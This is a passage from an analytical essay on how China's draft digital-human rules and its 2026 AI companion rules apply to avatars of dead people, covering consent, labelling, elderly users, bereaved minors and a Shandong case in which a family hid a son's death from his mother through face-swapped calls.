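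### What a breach would cost

Under Article 24, Ma explains, regulators could first warn a company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refused, or the circumstances were serious, they could suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan would apply only if a violation endangered people's life and health and had harmful consequences. A company that made an avatar of a dead person without valid consent would therefore normally risk a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, and probably no fine if it deleted the avatar when told to.

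At Super Brain's April 2026 prices, a fine of 100,000 yuan equals the revenue from between ten and a hundred avatars, which would hurt the company but not ruin it. For someone who animates photographs for ten yuan, even the minimum fine equals the revenue from a thousand orders, though regulators would first have to find the seller. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, heavier penalties may apply where other laws provide for them. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases, but it is uncertain whether using a dead person's data without their consent violates that law.

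### The missing rule and Article 49

None of the summaries above by lawyers and officials mentions a rule about dead people or a power for near relatives to consent, but the draft may still contain either. Huang Chunlin was writing for retailers, who have little reason to ask about the dead. Ma's analysis is broader, covering the draft's definitions, the protection of personality rights and the position of minors, so it would probably have mentioned a special rule for the dead. For children under 14, who cannot consent for themselves, the draft requires a parent or guardian to give separate consent before anyone processes their data.

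Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law deals most directly with a dead person's data. After someone dies, near relatives may exercise the rights in that chapter of the law over the person's data, such as the rights to consult, copy, correct and delete it. They may do so for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the dead person arranged otherwise while alive. The Civil Code defines near relatives as the spouse, parents, children, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren.

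The best argument that those rights include having an avatar made starts from the open-ended list. The same chapter opens with a person's right to decide how others process his or her data. If near relatives take over that right too, a daughter can choose to have an avatar made of her father. Her comfort in grief also seems a legitimate interest. And if she may copy his messages from a company that holds them, it would be odd if she could do nothing with the copy.

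Article 49 probably helps a daughter collect the material for an avatar without giving her the permission that Article 7 requires. The four rights it names all concern existing records, whereas an avatar produces words and actions that the dead person never chose. The law's rules on giving and withdrawing consent are in a different chapter. Article 49 also lets relatives act for their own interests, which is different from letting them speak for the dead person. The article's history supports this reading. The second draft of the law, published in April 2021, would have passed all of a dead person's rights under the chapter to near relatives. Legislators then added the list of four rights, the requirement of a legitimate interest and the exception for the dead person's own arrangements before passing the law that August.

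### Three ways to read the consent rule

The CAC is unlikely to have wanted the need for consent to end at death, although that is the simplest reading. Under Article 13 of the Civil Code, a person can hold civil rights from birth until death, so a dead man is no longer a natural person whose agreement anyone needs. Consent also protects people from harms that the dead can no longer suffer, such as fraud in their name or humiliation at work. But Article 49 would have little point if anyone could freely use a person's data after death, and Article 994 of the Civil Code lets near relatives sue over certain wrongs to the dead. If consent ended at death, a company that had needed a man's permission to copy him could do so for any paying stranger as soon as he died.

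Super Brain's clients sign the authorisation themselves, so the company already works as if relatives may consent for the dead. Relatives usually know the person best, and Chinese law already relies on them to look after a dead person's data and reputation. The rule for children also shows that the CAC accepts someone else's signature when a person cannot sign for themselves.

The comparison with children has limits. A guardian has to act in the child's best interests, while a mourner who consents for her dead father is also the customer and has her own interest in the avatar. Guardianship also ends when the child dies. Under the draft, the couple with an avatar of their nine-year-old daughter could have consented for her while she was alive, but they may have lost that power when she died, which is when they first had a reason to use it. The CAC let guardians consent for children but seems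 to have named no one who can consent for the dead, and a strict judge could treat that omission as deliberate.

A third possibility is that only consent given in life counts. This is closest to the wording of Article 7, which requires the consent of the natural person and nobody else. It also fits the view of Huang Jinquan, who puts respect for individual rights and the dignity of life first among the principles that should guide AI resurrection. But it would make most of the current trade unlawful, including Zhang Xinyu's avatar, because few people who died before 2023 can have considered the question. Chinese rules don't normally apply to past acts, but a company that keeps an avatar running also keeps processing the data, so the rules could still apply to it. Lifetime consent also can't be withdrawn after the person dies, though a man who agreed to a stiff talking photograph in 2024 might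 have been horrified by what the same permission allows in 2034.

*Who Owns the Dead* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026), an article on the reform of Brazil's Civil Code, compares French, German and Californian law and proposes four principles for digital replicas. Two of them, "ante-mortem autonomy" and "bounded succession", suggest that a person's decisions in life should come first and that heirs should inherit only limited powers.

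China already has a rule of this kind for organs. Under Article 1006 of the Civil Code, nobody may donate the organs of a dead person who refused while alive. Otherwise, the spouse, adult children and parents may decide together, in writing, to donate them. This seems the best model for avatars. It would protect people who hated the idea while still letting families make avatars of people who never thought about it. The comparison is imperfect because a donation happens once and can save a life, while an avatar may go on talking for years. Relatives would therefore also need a way to end it. Judges could not easily read such a detailed procedure into Article 7, so the CAC or the legislature would have to write it.

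### A hypothetical family dispute

Suppose the CAC has issued the draft unchanged, and a widower dies. His daughter orders an interactive avatar of him from a company in Nanjing, and his son objects. Months later, the family finds a letter in which their father wrote that he did not want anyone to recreate him with AI. Lei, Ma and colleagues recorded fears that make such a letter plausible.

| | Consent ends with death | Relatives may consent | Only consent given in life counts |
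|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sign for the father? | Nobody needs to | The daughter, perhaps only together with her brother | Only the father, before he died |
| Who may withdraw? | Nobody | The daughter, and perhaps her brother | Nobody, because no valid consent exists |
| What does the letter change? | Nothing under Article 7 | It probably cancels the daughter's authority | Nothing, since the avatar was already unlawful |
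| What must the company delete? | Nothing on the father's account | His data and the avatar, once consent falls away | His data and the avatar, even before anyone finds the letter |

If relatives may consent, the hardest period to resolve is the one before the letter turns up. Both children have the same standing, and neither Article 7 nor Article 49 seems to rank them. If the law required every child to sign, the brother could stop the avatar before the company began. If one signature were enough but any child could withdraw consent, he could stop it a few weeks later. If only the child who signed could withdraw, the outcome would depend on who reached the company first.

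The organ rule favours the brother, and that seems right before the company starts making the avatar. Neither child can be sure what their father wanted, and the sister loses only something she has never had. Once she has talked to the avatar every night for months, the brother's objection is weaker. He doesn't have to talk to it, and deleting it might feel to her like a second death. If she posts videos of it online, he can no longer avoid it, and his objection becomes stronger again.

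The letter changes this balance because it is evidence of what the father wanted. Under Article 49, any arrangements the dead person made while alive take priority, and the article does not require a particular form. A handwritten letter could therefore be enough, even if it does not meet the formal requirements for a will. If the daughter's power to consent comes from that article or works in a similar way, the letter should override her consent. The father's exact words would matter. "I do not want an AI version of me" is clear, but "let me rest in peace" could be a request for a quiet funeral.

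The letter would not necessarily make the company's earlier work unlawful. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent doesn't invalidate what a company did beforehand, and a judge might treat a letter that nobody knew about in the same way. If only consent given during the father's lifetime counts, the company broke the rules from the first day, because it never had his agreement. Article 24 begins with warnings and orders to correct, so a company that deleted the avatar promptly would probably avoid a fine in either case.

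Even if consent ends with death, the brother can still act, because he is alive and controls his own data. The material his sister handed over may well include his face in family videos and his messages in a group chat, and he could demand that the company remove them. Losing a few clips would not stop the avatar, but the company might decide that the family's money was not worth the trouble. The draft would also require the company to run a complaints channel and answer him promptly.

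No version of the rule would cover every case, because the duty to delete falls on the company and the daughter still has the photographs and messages on her phone. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle data for personal or family affairs, so she might be able to build another avatar at home.

### How lawyers and the industry responded

Zhang Zewei welcomed the draft. Super Brain already collects authorisations, so stricter rules would add less to its costs than to those of the sellers who undercut it. But those authorisations come from relatives. If officials decide that only the dead person could have consented, the authorisations will be evidence that Super Brain lacked valid consent.

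Ma supports the aim of the draft but criticises its "one-size-fits-all" approach. Ma argues that large platforms already have monitoring software and human reviewers because earlier rules required them, while the same duties could hold back small and medium-sized platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives platforms different duties according to their users and the risks they create. Ma also thinks that the duties of the three roles overlap too much, and that individuals working on personal creative projects should face lighter requirements than large commercial providers.

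This criticism is partly right. Super Brain could not support a content-review department like ByteDance's, and it has little need for one when only a single family hears each conversation. But by Ma's account, the draft would already adjust its staffing and technology requirements to the scale of the business. On the same day, the CAC also published a separate draft that would simplify the rules on notice, consent and audits for companies that process personal information on a small scale, according to CMS's *China seeks public comments for Draft Rules on Simplified Personal Information Protection* (2026).

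The consent requirement is a poor one to relax for small firms. A seller working from home needs the same face and voice as a large company, can do the same harm with them, and is the least likely to ask who is in the photograph. Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told China National Radio that cheap tools now let any ordinary user create and publish a digital human. Yu therefore welcomed the draft's attempt to spread responsibility beyond a few large platforms. That argument applies well to someone who uploads a dead stranger's picture to the cheapest seller on a shopping platform.

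Ma also asks how the draft would fit with the Civil Code, which requires a platform that receives a complaint to forward it to the person who posted the material and take measures such as removing it. The draft would add duties to suspend services and cancel digital humans in risky cases. A cautious platform might respond by deleting any avatar that one relative complained about, which would give the brother in the invented dispute a veto that legislators did not intend.

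Beijing's aims for the draft help explain its gap. The CAC's stated aims were healthy and standardised development, the public interest and order online, according to Li's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026). AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) lists harm to children and threats to social stability among the risks the regulator hoped to prevent, and Reuters interpreted the draft as an effort to keep control as AI advances. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, places the draft among several measures from the same weeks, including the companion rules, new ethics-review rules and standards for humanoid robots. The lawyers see in these measures a common concern with how human-like machines influence their users.

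That concern covers mourners much better than the dead. Warnings about addiction and help for suicidal users would protect Zhang Xinyu, but these accounts barely mention her father's interests. The CAC may not have thought about people like him, which would be a reason not to read much into its silence.

### The draft's status

In July, two months after the consultation closed, Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) still listed the draft as "processing consultation". On 5 August, Chen urged the authorities to bring it into force soon. The CAC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The delay is not unusual for the CAC, since it took about nineteen months to finalise its draft rules on face recognition, though only about three months for its 2023 draft on generative AI.

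Until the CAC finalizes the draft, Article 7 is not binding, and a company that builds an avatar of a dead person must follow the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires separate consent for sensitive information, so it is already unclear who can give that consent for a dead person, and it will remain unclear if the CAC abandons the draft.

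## The mother who was not told her son had died

In April 2026, the month the CAC published its draft, a video spread on Chinese social media of an elderly woman in Shandong province chatting on a video call with an avatar of her only son, who had died in a car accident. Unlike Zhang Xinyu, who always knew that her father's avatar was a program, the woman believed she was talking to her son. Super Brain had made the avatar for her family. A related hashtag drew over 90 million views on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, according to AFP's report in The Star.

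The draft's consent rule would protect the son, if it protects the dead at all, but not his mother, because nobody copied her. The draft would protect her mainly through a different article, which requires a label on the screen.

### Who ordered the calls and who spoke

The dead man's son ordered the AI copy. NDTV's *Family In China Creates AI Clone To Keep Son Alive* describes how he contacted Zhang Zewei and how the family supplied photographs, videos and recordings, including samples of the man's dialect. The copy leaned forward while speaking, as the man had. The man's mother was in her eighties and had heart disease, and the relatives feared what the news would do to her, so they let her believe that he had moved to another city for work.

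In *Mother Reportedly Doesn't Know Her Son Died*, Tangermann relays part of a conversation in which the mother asked the avatar to call more often and said she missed him. The avatar replied that he was too busy to talk for long, and that he would come home to look after her once he had earned enough money. The excuse was plausible, and it was also practical because a short call leaves the avatar less time to make mistakes.

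According to CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, Zhang Zewei performed the call himself while software laid the dead man's face and voice over his own. Headlines about an "AI clone" suggest instead that a program chose the words, and City News Service describes the figure as an artificial reconstruction and mentions no actor. CGTN is probably right, because its account is more detailed and Walsh reported in 2023 that Super Brain sold calls with a disguised member of staff. If so, Zhang heard the mother ask when her son would come home and had to make up an answer. He said he had not expected to hear the word "mom".

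News reports conflict on when these events happened. Yan's South China Morning Post article, *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, credits the Jiangsu outlet Litchi News and places the accident at the beginning of "last year", which a reader in April 2026 would take to mean early 2025. NDTV added that the mother still did not know. But on 24 April CGTN reported that the video dated from July 2023, that the mother had since died, and that the family had allowed Zhang Zewei to publish it. Perhaps someone retold the 2023 story without changing "last year". If so, the son died in early 2022, which fits CGTN's statement that the call took place more than a year after his death.

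CGTN and NDTV describe the calls as daily, but no report says how many there were or when they stopped. If the earlier date is right, the family had already hidden the death for about a year when Super Brain began this kind of work in March 2023, so they would have used the avatar to continue an existing lie.

Almost everything known about the case comes from Zhang Zewei, who had a service to sell. Tangermann could not find the original Litchi News report or verify Zhang's claims, and none of these reports quotes an interview with the family. The video shows the woman talking to the figure on the screen, but not whether the calls helped her over the following months.

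### The case for a "well-intentioned lie"

People disagreed over whether the family had been kind or cruel. One Chinese user quoted by CGTN said they had seen "the positive side of AI" for the first time in a long while, and another accused Zhang Zewei of exploiting goodwill to promote himself. Tangermann found Reddit users who thought the lie would harm the woman more than the truth would. Others wanted tighter rules because swindlers could use the same tools.

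Zhang Zewei told AFP that it was a "well-intentioned lie", and he had the family's consent. He joked to Litchi News that he was in the business of "deceiving people's emotions", but added that the aim was to comfort the living.

Families told lies like this long before they could buy avatars. The South China Morning Post notes that children commonly hide a death from elderly parents in poor health. It reported that a man named Sun used face-swapping software to pose as his late father for his 91-year-old grandmother. His video about it received 5 million views, and one commenter called it the best use of the technology. Chinese law also accommodates the custom. Under Article 1219 of the Civil Code, when it is inadvisable to explain the risks of an operation to a patient, doctors must explain them to the near relatives and obtain their consent instead.

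Super Brain grew out of such a lie, told in the calls to a friend's grandmother. In a first-person account in Zhoushan Evening News, an entrepreneur whose story matches that of Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, writes that he could do the work but did not know whether it was right. He did it anyway, and when he saw the old woman smile, he decided it was meaningful, perhaps even a way of saving people.

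Once a family has decided to hide a son's death, his silence is itself painful, because his mother wonders why he never calls. A call from the avatar may well be kinder than none at that point, and this is a better argument for the avatar than her smile.

The family's main reason for lying in the first place was concern for her heart. The fear was reasonable, since sudden grief can bring on a heart attack, and the danger is greatest in the first days after the news. But a danger concentrated in a few days is a much better reason to choose the moment carefully, with a doctor nearby and relatives in the house, than to never tell her. The medical custom of keeping quiet about a diagnosis is also a limited justification, because Zhang Zewei did more than withhold a fact. He supplied an avatar that posed as her living son and made promises.

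### What the mother lost

She could not hold a funeral for her son, sweep his grave or accept condolences. In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang Zhenhui of Tsinghua University examines avatars from the standpoint of Confucian ethics, which holds that people should mourn with grief and sacrifice with reverence. Wang thinks an avatar can help people express both, preferably as part of a ritual, but considers it disrespectful to treat the avatar as a replacement for the dead person. The personator of the title was a living person who represented the dead at ancient sacrifices, and everyone present knew he was playing a part. Zhang Zewei played a similar part for the mother, but she did not know her son had died.

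The lie also spared her pain, and one could argue that mourning is worth little to someone it might kill. That argument would be more convincing if the calls had left her content. She believed that her only child was alive, too busy to talk and always about to come home. A mother can grieve over that too, and the grief has no natural end because he might visit next month. She probably never learned the truth, in which case she died still waiting for him. The lie was also unfair to her son, because it made him seem to neglect her.

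The mother never agreed to this, and her family could not consent for her. Relatives may have some authority over a dead man's likeness. CGTN mentions a provision in the draft against infringing the privacy of the dead without their relatives' knowledge, so if CGTN is right, the CAC did not overlook the dead entirely. But that authority concerns the son, while his mother was alive, and nothing in the reports suggests that she was unable to make her own decisions. The 16 bereaved people in the University of Colorado Boulder experiment knew that they were talking to a program, and 科技小蘑菇 notes that a facilitator stayed with them in case they became upset. Their positive reactions are therefore not evidence that someone who did not know would be glad to talk to one.

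Some old people would be glad not to be told. A woman who had told her children for years that she never wanted to hear bad news would have come close to giving them permission. A parent may also suspect the truth and not ask. A commenter on Sun's video thought that his grandmother might have understood better than anyone and simply needed the comfort. CGTN reports that if the Shandong mother suspected anything, she never mentioned it. But silence should not count for much, because a family can read almost any silence as agreement.

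Publishing the video is harder to defend than making the call, which was at least meant to help her. The video turned her private worry into publicity for a company. If CGTN's date is right and she was still alive in July 2023, using her face required her consent, and nobody could have asked for it without revealing the secret. The user who complained of self-promotion had a point, even if the family was right to lie.

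### How the lie grows

A lie about a death has to be maintained. The Hangzhou newspaper Qianjiang Evening News (2026) reports in *小孩不知妈妈去世每天都要找* that Mr Li, whose wife died in July 2025, told his three-year-old that she had gone away to work. The child began watching passing high-speed trains, hoping she was on one. When the child grew suspicious, Li changed his story and said she was working abroad. Strangers online offered to act as an "electronic mum" whom the child could phone at any time. Li plans to tell the truth gradually, following a psychologist's advice.

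The Shandong family's story had similar weak points. A son who works in another province can miss one Spring Festival, but after several his mother will want to know why. Whoever played the son made new promises on every call and had to remember them on later ones. The calls also made confession harder. In the first week, the family would have had to tell her that her son was dead. After months of calls, they would also have had to tell her that the man she had been confiding in was a stranger hired by her grandson.

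An 80-year-old with heart disease may die before she discovers such a lie, and the family may have counted on that. Li has to plan for the truth because his child will grow up and find out, but the Shandong family could hope never to need a plan, and none of the reports mentions one. A few calls made while the family arranged to tell her would have been easier to accept than a daily performance that could end only with her death.

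The objection about swindlers has less to do with this family. Criminals could clone faces without learning how from Super Brain. Litchi News's *小伙用AI复原逝者同时做反诈宣传* (2026) reports that Zhang Zewei has made videos warning about AI fraud since May 2023, using almost the same technology as for the dead. Xinhua's commentary *别让AI小海把真心做成生意* (2026) describes a case that involved no dead relative. Sellers used an invented boy called Xiaohai to win old people's sympathy, and a 79-year-old who lived alone travelled a long way to find him. The family's deception did leave the mother more exposed in one respect, because they could hardly warn her that a familiar face on a video call might be fake.

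### What a label would have changed

Article 13 of the April draft would require the area where the figure appears to carry a conspicuous notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) throughout the service. Huang Chunlin explains that the duty would fall on providers, users and the platforms that distribute the content, such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Using an actor would not avoid the duty, and Huang puts realistic, interactive figures with a human operator among the riskiest kinds.

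The draft would add to labelling rules that the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025 and that took effect on 1 September that year. Those rules require AI-generated content to carry both an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit label in the file's metadata, which identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company that produced it. For a video, the provider must put an explicit label on the opening frame and near the player, while labels in the middle or at the end are optional. Someone who joins a shop's livestream halfway through could miss an opening notice, which is presumably why the CAC wants the new label to stay on screen.

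A permanent label would probably have made the Shandong deception riskier without ending it. City News Service reports that someone helped the woman switch on the tablet. She might not have been able to read small characters beside her son's face, or have known what a "digital human" was, and a relative could have told her the term was the name of the app. A spoken notice would be far harder to explain away. The 2025 rules allow one for audio, but Article 13, as Huang Chunlin describes it, requires only an on-screen notice.

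The family could also have covered the label with tape. The 2025 rules forbid maliciously removing or hiding a label, but a grandson trying to protect his grandmother's heart would say he meant no malice, and a judge might well agree.

### Whether the rules reach a family call

The April draft would apply to services offered to the public in China, and Super Brain sells to anyone who meets its conditions. The grandson could argue that a call between relatives is private. But Huang Chunlin defines a provider as an organisation that offers the making or publishing of digital humans directly to the public, and that definition depends on who can buy the service, not how many people watch. A photographer who takes family portraits also serves the public, even if the pictures never leave the house. Super Brain would therefore probably have to label the call.

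The grandson's legal position is less certain, because he ordered the performance but did not produce it. Sun did the face-swapping himself and offered no service to anyone, so the draft probably would not cover him, though it might cover the company behind his software. The same lie to a grandmother could therefore break the rules if the family pays for it but be lawful if a grandson produces it himself.

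The rules already in force are weaker on this point. The 2025 labelling rules build on January 2023 regulations on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that software has generated or altered. Those regulations, which were in force when the video appeared in July 2023, cover swapped faces and imitated voices. They require a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public, but a company could argue that misleading one mother does not count as misleading the public.

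The 2025 rules also contain an exception that suits such a family. A provider may supply content without an explicit label if the customer asks for it and the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling and proper use. The provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The customer must declare the content as AI-generated when publishing it on a platform, but showing it to a grandmother would hardly count as publishing it. Huang Chunlin mentions no such exception in Article 13. A company might argue that the exception still applies because the article also refers to the national labelling rules, but requiring a notice to stay up throughout would mean little if any customer could decline it.

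Enforcement would be difficult even if the draft clearly applied. Regulators often learn of breaches from complaints, and the mother, the only person with reason to complain about this call, did not know anything was wrong. The public video is much easier to police, so millions of strangers who already knew the story would see the label, but the mother might not. A ban on simulating an elderly user's relatives, which the CAC had proposed for the companion rules, would have addressed her situation more directly.

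## The July 2026 companion rules and virtual relatives

The CAC dropped that ban before it issued the companion rules with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, so a company that sells conversational avatars of the dead must already follow them, whether or not the April draft is adopted. The rules protect the person who talks to an avatar, but no article requires the consent of the person the avatar imitates, and none mentions bereavement.

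### Which avatars the rules cover

City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, translates the full text of the rules in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Article 2 applies the rules to services that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. This interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, sound or video. The rules do not cover customer service, question answering, office assistants, teaching or research tools if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

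A program that answers a daughter in her father's manner every evening fits that definition almost exactly. So does a text chatbot that imitates him using his messages, because the definition does not require a human appearance. The April draft seems not to cover such chatbots. A fixed memorial video probably falls outside the rules, since it plays the same sentences however the viewer responds.

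It is less clear whether the rules cover a video call in which a human operator impersonates the dead man. AI supplies the face and voice, but the operator supplies the personality and chooses the words, so a company could argue that no AI imitates anyone's thinking. Article 18 supports this argument because it requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person, which would be untrue of such a call. If Zhang Zewei performed the call to the mother in Shandong himself, as CGTN reported, the rules might not have covered it even if they had existed at the time.

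The CAC's December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuing". In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text added the word and the list of excluded services, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* still finds the phrase murky and notes that providers have to interpret it themselves. A seller whose avatars are available all year would have a weak case that its service is not continuing, even if clients call only on holidays and anniversaries, because the definition describes the service and not each client's habits. A cemetery whose visitors talk to a replica once, at the grave, has a stronger case.

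### What a provider owes a mourner

Article 8 forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* treats damage to relationships as part of the offence, while Just Security treats it as an alternative to dependence. The difference matters for someone like Zhang Xinyu, who called her father's avatar every night but does not seem to have withdrawn from her living mother. On Sixth Tone's reading, a company could encourage her calls as long as they did not damage her other relationships. Article 10 narrows that gap by forbidding providers to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service, whether or not anyone is harmed.

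It is hard to say when a loving avatar caters too much. *把逝去亲人“留”在AI里的人* (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026) describes a Ms Yang who recreated her late grandfather in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. She asked when he would visit her in a dream, and the avatar answered that he would come soon, once he had finished what he was busy with. Her real grandfather might well have said the same. A company could less easily use that defence for a stern father's avatar that approved of everything his daughter did.

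The same article bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. An avatar of a dead mother that begged her son to renew his subscription would surely break that rule. Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave, by voice, keyword or button, and bars it from prolonging the conversation to keep the user there.

Providers must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but the translated text applies it to everyone. A daughter who talks to the avatar for half an hour every evening would never see it. If the provider notices that she relies too heavily on the avatar, it must prominently display a statement that the conversation is AI-generated.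 The rules do not define heavy reliance. Most mourners already know they are talking to an AI. Ms Liu, whose boyfriend died in June 2026, told Yangtse Evening Post that she was very clear his AI version could not replace him. She opened it only when she missed him badly and wanted a reply.

Article 13 imposes stricter duties in a crisis. A provider that notices extreme emotional swings in a user must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly threatens suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

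Ordinary grief could set off the milder response. *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (The Paper, 2026) describes two women who cried during their first conversation. Luo Mengmeng had recreated the grandfather who was closest to her after her father died. Li Hui, whose father died in a road accident in 2015, gave the software only three facts: that he was her father, how and when he died, and that he would call her by her childhood name. It used the name at once, and she wept at her desk at work. Neither woman seems to have been in danger. "I want to be with you" is an ordinary thing to tell a dead parent but also a possible sign of suicidal intent, and a program can only estimate which the user means.

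The rules leave open whether the calming words should come in the dead person's voice. A father's avatar might persuade his daughter to call a friend when a pop-up would not. But it would work because of her attachment to his voice, which is the kind of influence that worries regulators.

Article 16 requires companies to get separate consent before they train a model on the user's sensitive personal information from these conversations. A widow's account of her own depression would count as sensitive health data, while a story about a family holiday probably would not. The clause may also not cover her description of her husband's last illness, since that is his information and he is not the user.

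A provider must carry out a security assessment and report it to the provincial internet regulator when it has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security. Super Brain, with perhaps a few thousand bereaved customers, is far below both thresholds. But a provider of any size must also file an assessment when it launches a companion service or adds a related function. The assessment covers how the provider recognises and handles users in crisis, how long people use the service, and how the provider protects minors and the elderly. Just Security notes that it has no separate heading for emotional dependence.

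### The clause on elderly users' relatives

The CAC's consultation notice of December 2025, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted, invited comments until 25 January 2026. Article 13 of the draft rules would have barred providers from offering services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or people in specific relationships with the user. It made no exception for users who knew the relative was dead and still wanted an avatar. Because the ban covered only elderly users, a provider could not have sold a 70-year-old widow an avatar of her husband but could have sold one to her 40-year-old daughter.

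The final Article 15 contains no such ban. Providers must guide elderly users towards healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. Several other provisions that affect mourners also changed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating an elderly user's relatives | Unlawful | Lawful, with guidance and risk warnings |
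| Emotional companionship for minors | Lawful with a guardian's explicit consent | No virtual relatives or partners, even with consent |
| User who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
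| Fines under the rules themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC does not seem to have explained why it removed the clause. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* groups the change with the end of compulsory human takeover and interprets both as pragmatism. CGTN reported that when the rules came out, a CAC official acknowledged the benefits of AI in elderly care. Those benefits cannot fully explain the removal, because the December draft already encouraged companionship for the elderly in one article while banning simulated relatives in another. Perhaps companies or officials pointed out the conflict during the consultation. The ban would also have affected a large group, since China has 323 million people aged 60 or over and more than half of them live in "empty nests", without their children.

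Removing the clause was probably right. The clause would have stopped even a clear-headed widow from buying an avatar, for the sake of people like the mother in Shandong, whose problem was that nobody had told her the truth. A narrower rule could have required the company to check that an elderly user knew about the death. The final rules don't require this, although their general duty to disclose that the user is talking to AI would make a deception harder to keep up.

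Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. She finds that the American laws let users decide what artificial relationships they want and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and protects their real social ties. A ban on simulated relatives fits the Chinese approach well. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), however, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for sorting vulnerable people by too simple a standard and propose taking their mental state into account. That seems a better test for mourners, since a man of 35 whose wife died last week may need more protection than a woman of 75 who lost her husband ten years ago.

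### Whether a bereaved child may talk to a dead parent

The CAC dropped its proposed ban on virtual relatives for the elderly but imposed one for minors. Article 14 bars providers from offering anyone under 18 virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 may use other human-like services with the consent of a parent or guardian, but consent does not override this ban. The April draft also bars virtual relatives for minors, so a company could not avoid the rule by calling its product a digital human.

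Yangtse Evening Post quotes a man who wrote online in early July that his wife had died of an illness late the previous year. Her treatment had used up their savings, and he had a 12-year-old daughter to raise. He created a version of his wife in Doubao to ease his own longing for her. The newspaper does not say that the girl ever used it.

A lawyer for the company could say that "virtual relative" means an invented one, such as an app's ready-made big brother, and that this girl already had a mother. Article 6 also encourages services that care for children and support particular groups, which could include orphans. The reported motives behind the rules fit this reading. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) cites Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, who connects the rules to a few American cases in which young people killed themselves after interacting with AI companions. Those cases are very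 different from a girl listening to her mother's voice with her father.

The company would still probably lose. A digital mother is a virtual relative in the ordinary sense of the words, and a general encouragement in one article cannot override a specific ban in another. The drafting history hurts the company's case even more. In December the CAC proposed letting minors use emotional companions with a guardian's explicit consent, but by April it had replaced that proposal with a ban, having decided that parental consent was not enough for virtual relatives.

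There is little evidence on whether the ban is good for bereaved children. The youngest participant in the University of Colorado Boulder experiment was 22, and the accounts of children who recovered come from Zhang Zewei, who sells the avatars.

The best argument for an exception is that children, too, can have things left unresolved with a relative who has died. Ms Yang's grandfather, who had helped bring her up until she was four, died two days before her senior high school entrance exam, and she did not get to see him at the end. She still felt guilty years later, and the avatar comforted her. If Doubao had offered it at the time of the exam and the present rules had applied, she could not have used it. The rules also treat a 17-year-old the same as a four-year-old. A surviving parent usually knows the child better than a regulator does, and can sit in on the conversation and end it.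 The ban doesn't remove the child's wish to call, and because it covers only AI services, it doesn't stop a stranger from playing "electronic mum" over the telephone, as some offered to do for Mr Li's child.

A small child may not yet understand that death is permanent, and an avatar of her mother that answers every evening is strong evidence that it isn't. Li Hui, an adult, told The Paper that she avoided looking for flaws in her AI father's replies and chose to believe he was there. A four-year-old might believe it without making a choice. An adult also has decades of memories to compare with what the program makes up, but a child who was three when her mother died may have almost none, so the avatar's version of her mother could become the only one she knows. The child would also be inclined to obey the avatar.

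There is also some reason to worry about dependence. Just Security cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces. Over 20 percent tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. The survey was not about grief, but a grieving child has more reason than most to prefer talking with AI.

These objections seem strong enough to justify the ban for young children. They are much weaker for a 16-year-old who understands death and wants to say one thing to her father. A supervised session with a therapist would be a reasonable exception, but the rules do not provide one. A company may still give her a fixed video of him or, probably, the kind of program that was less popular in the Colorado experiment, which would talk about him in the third person.

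The ban will also fail to keep out some minors. The duties fall on providers, so Article 14 does not penalise a father who hands his daughter his phone. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors, but in July ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang (猫箱) had a privacy policy under which it "may" ask for proof of age. Just Security notes that children can register with an adult's identity number. With minor mode on, Maoxiang offers only four characters, all tutors of some kind.

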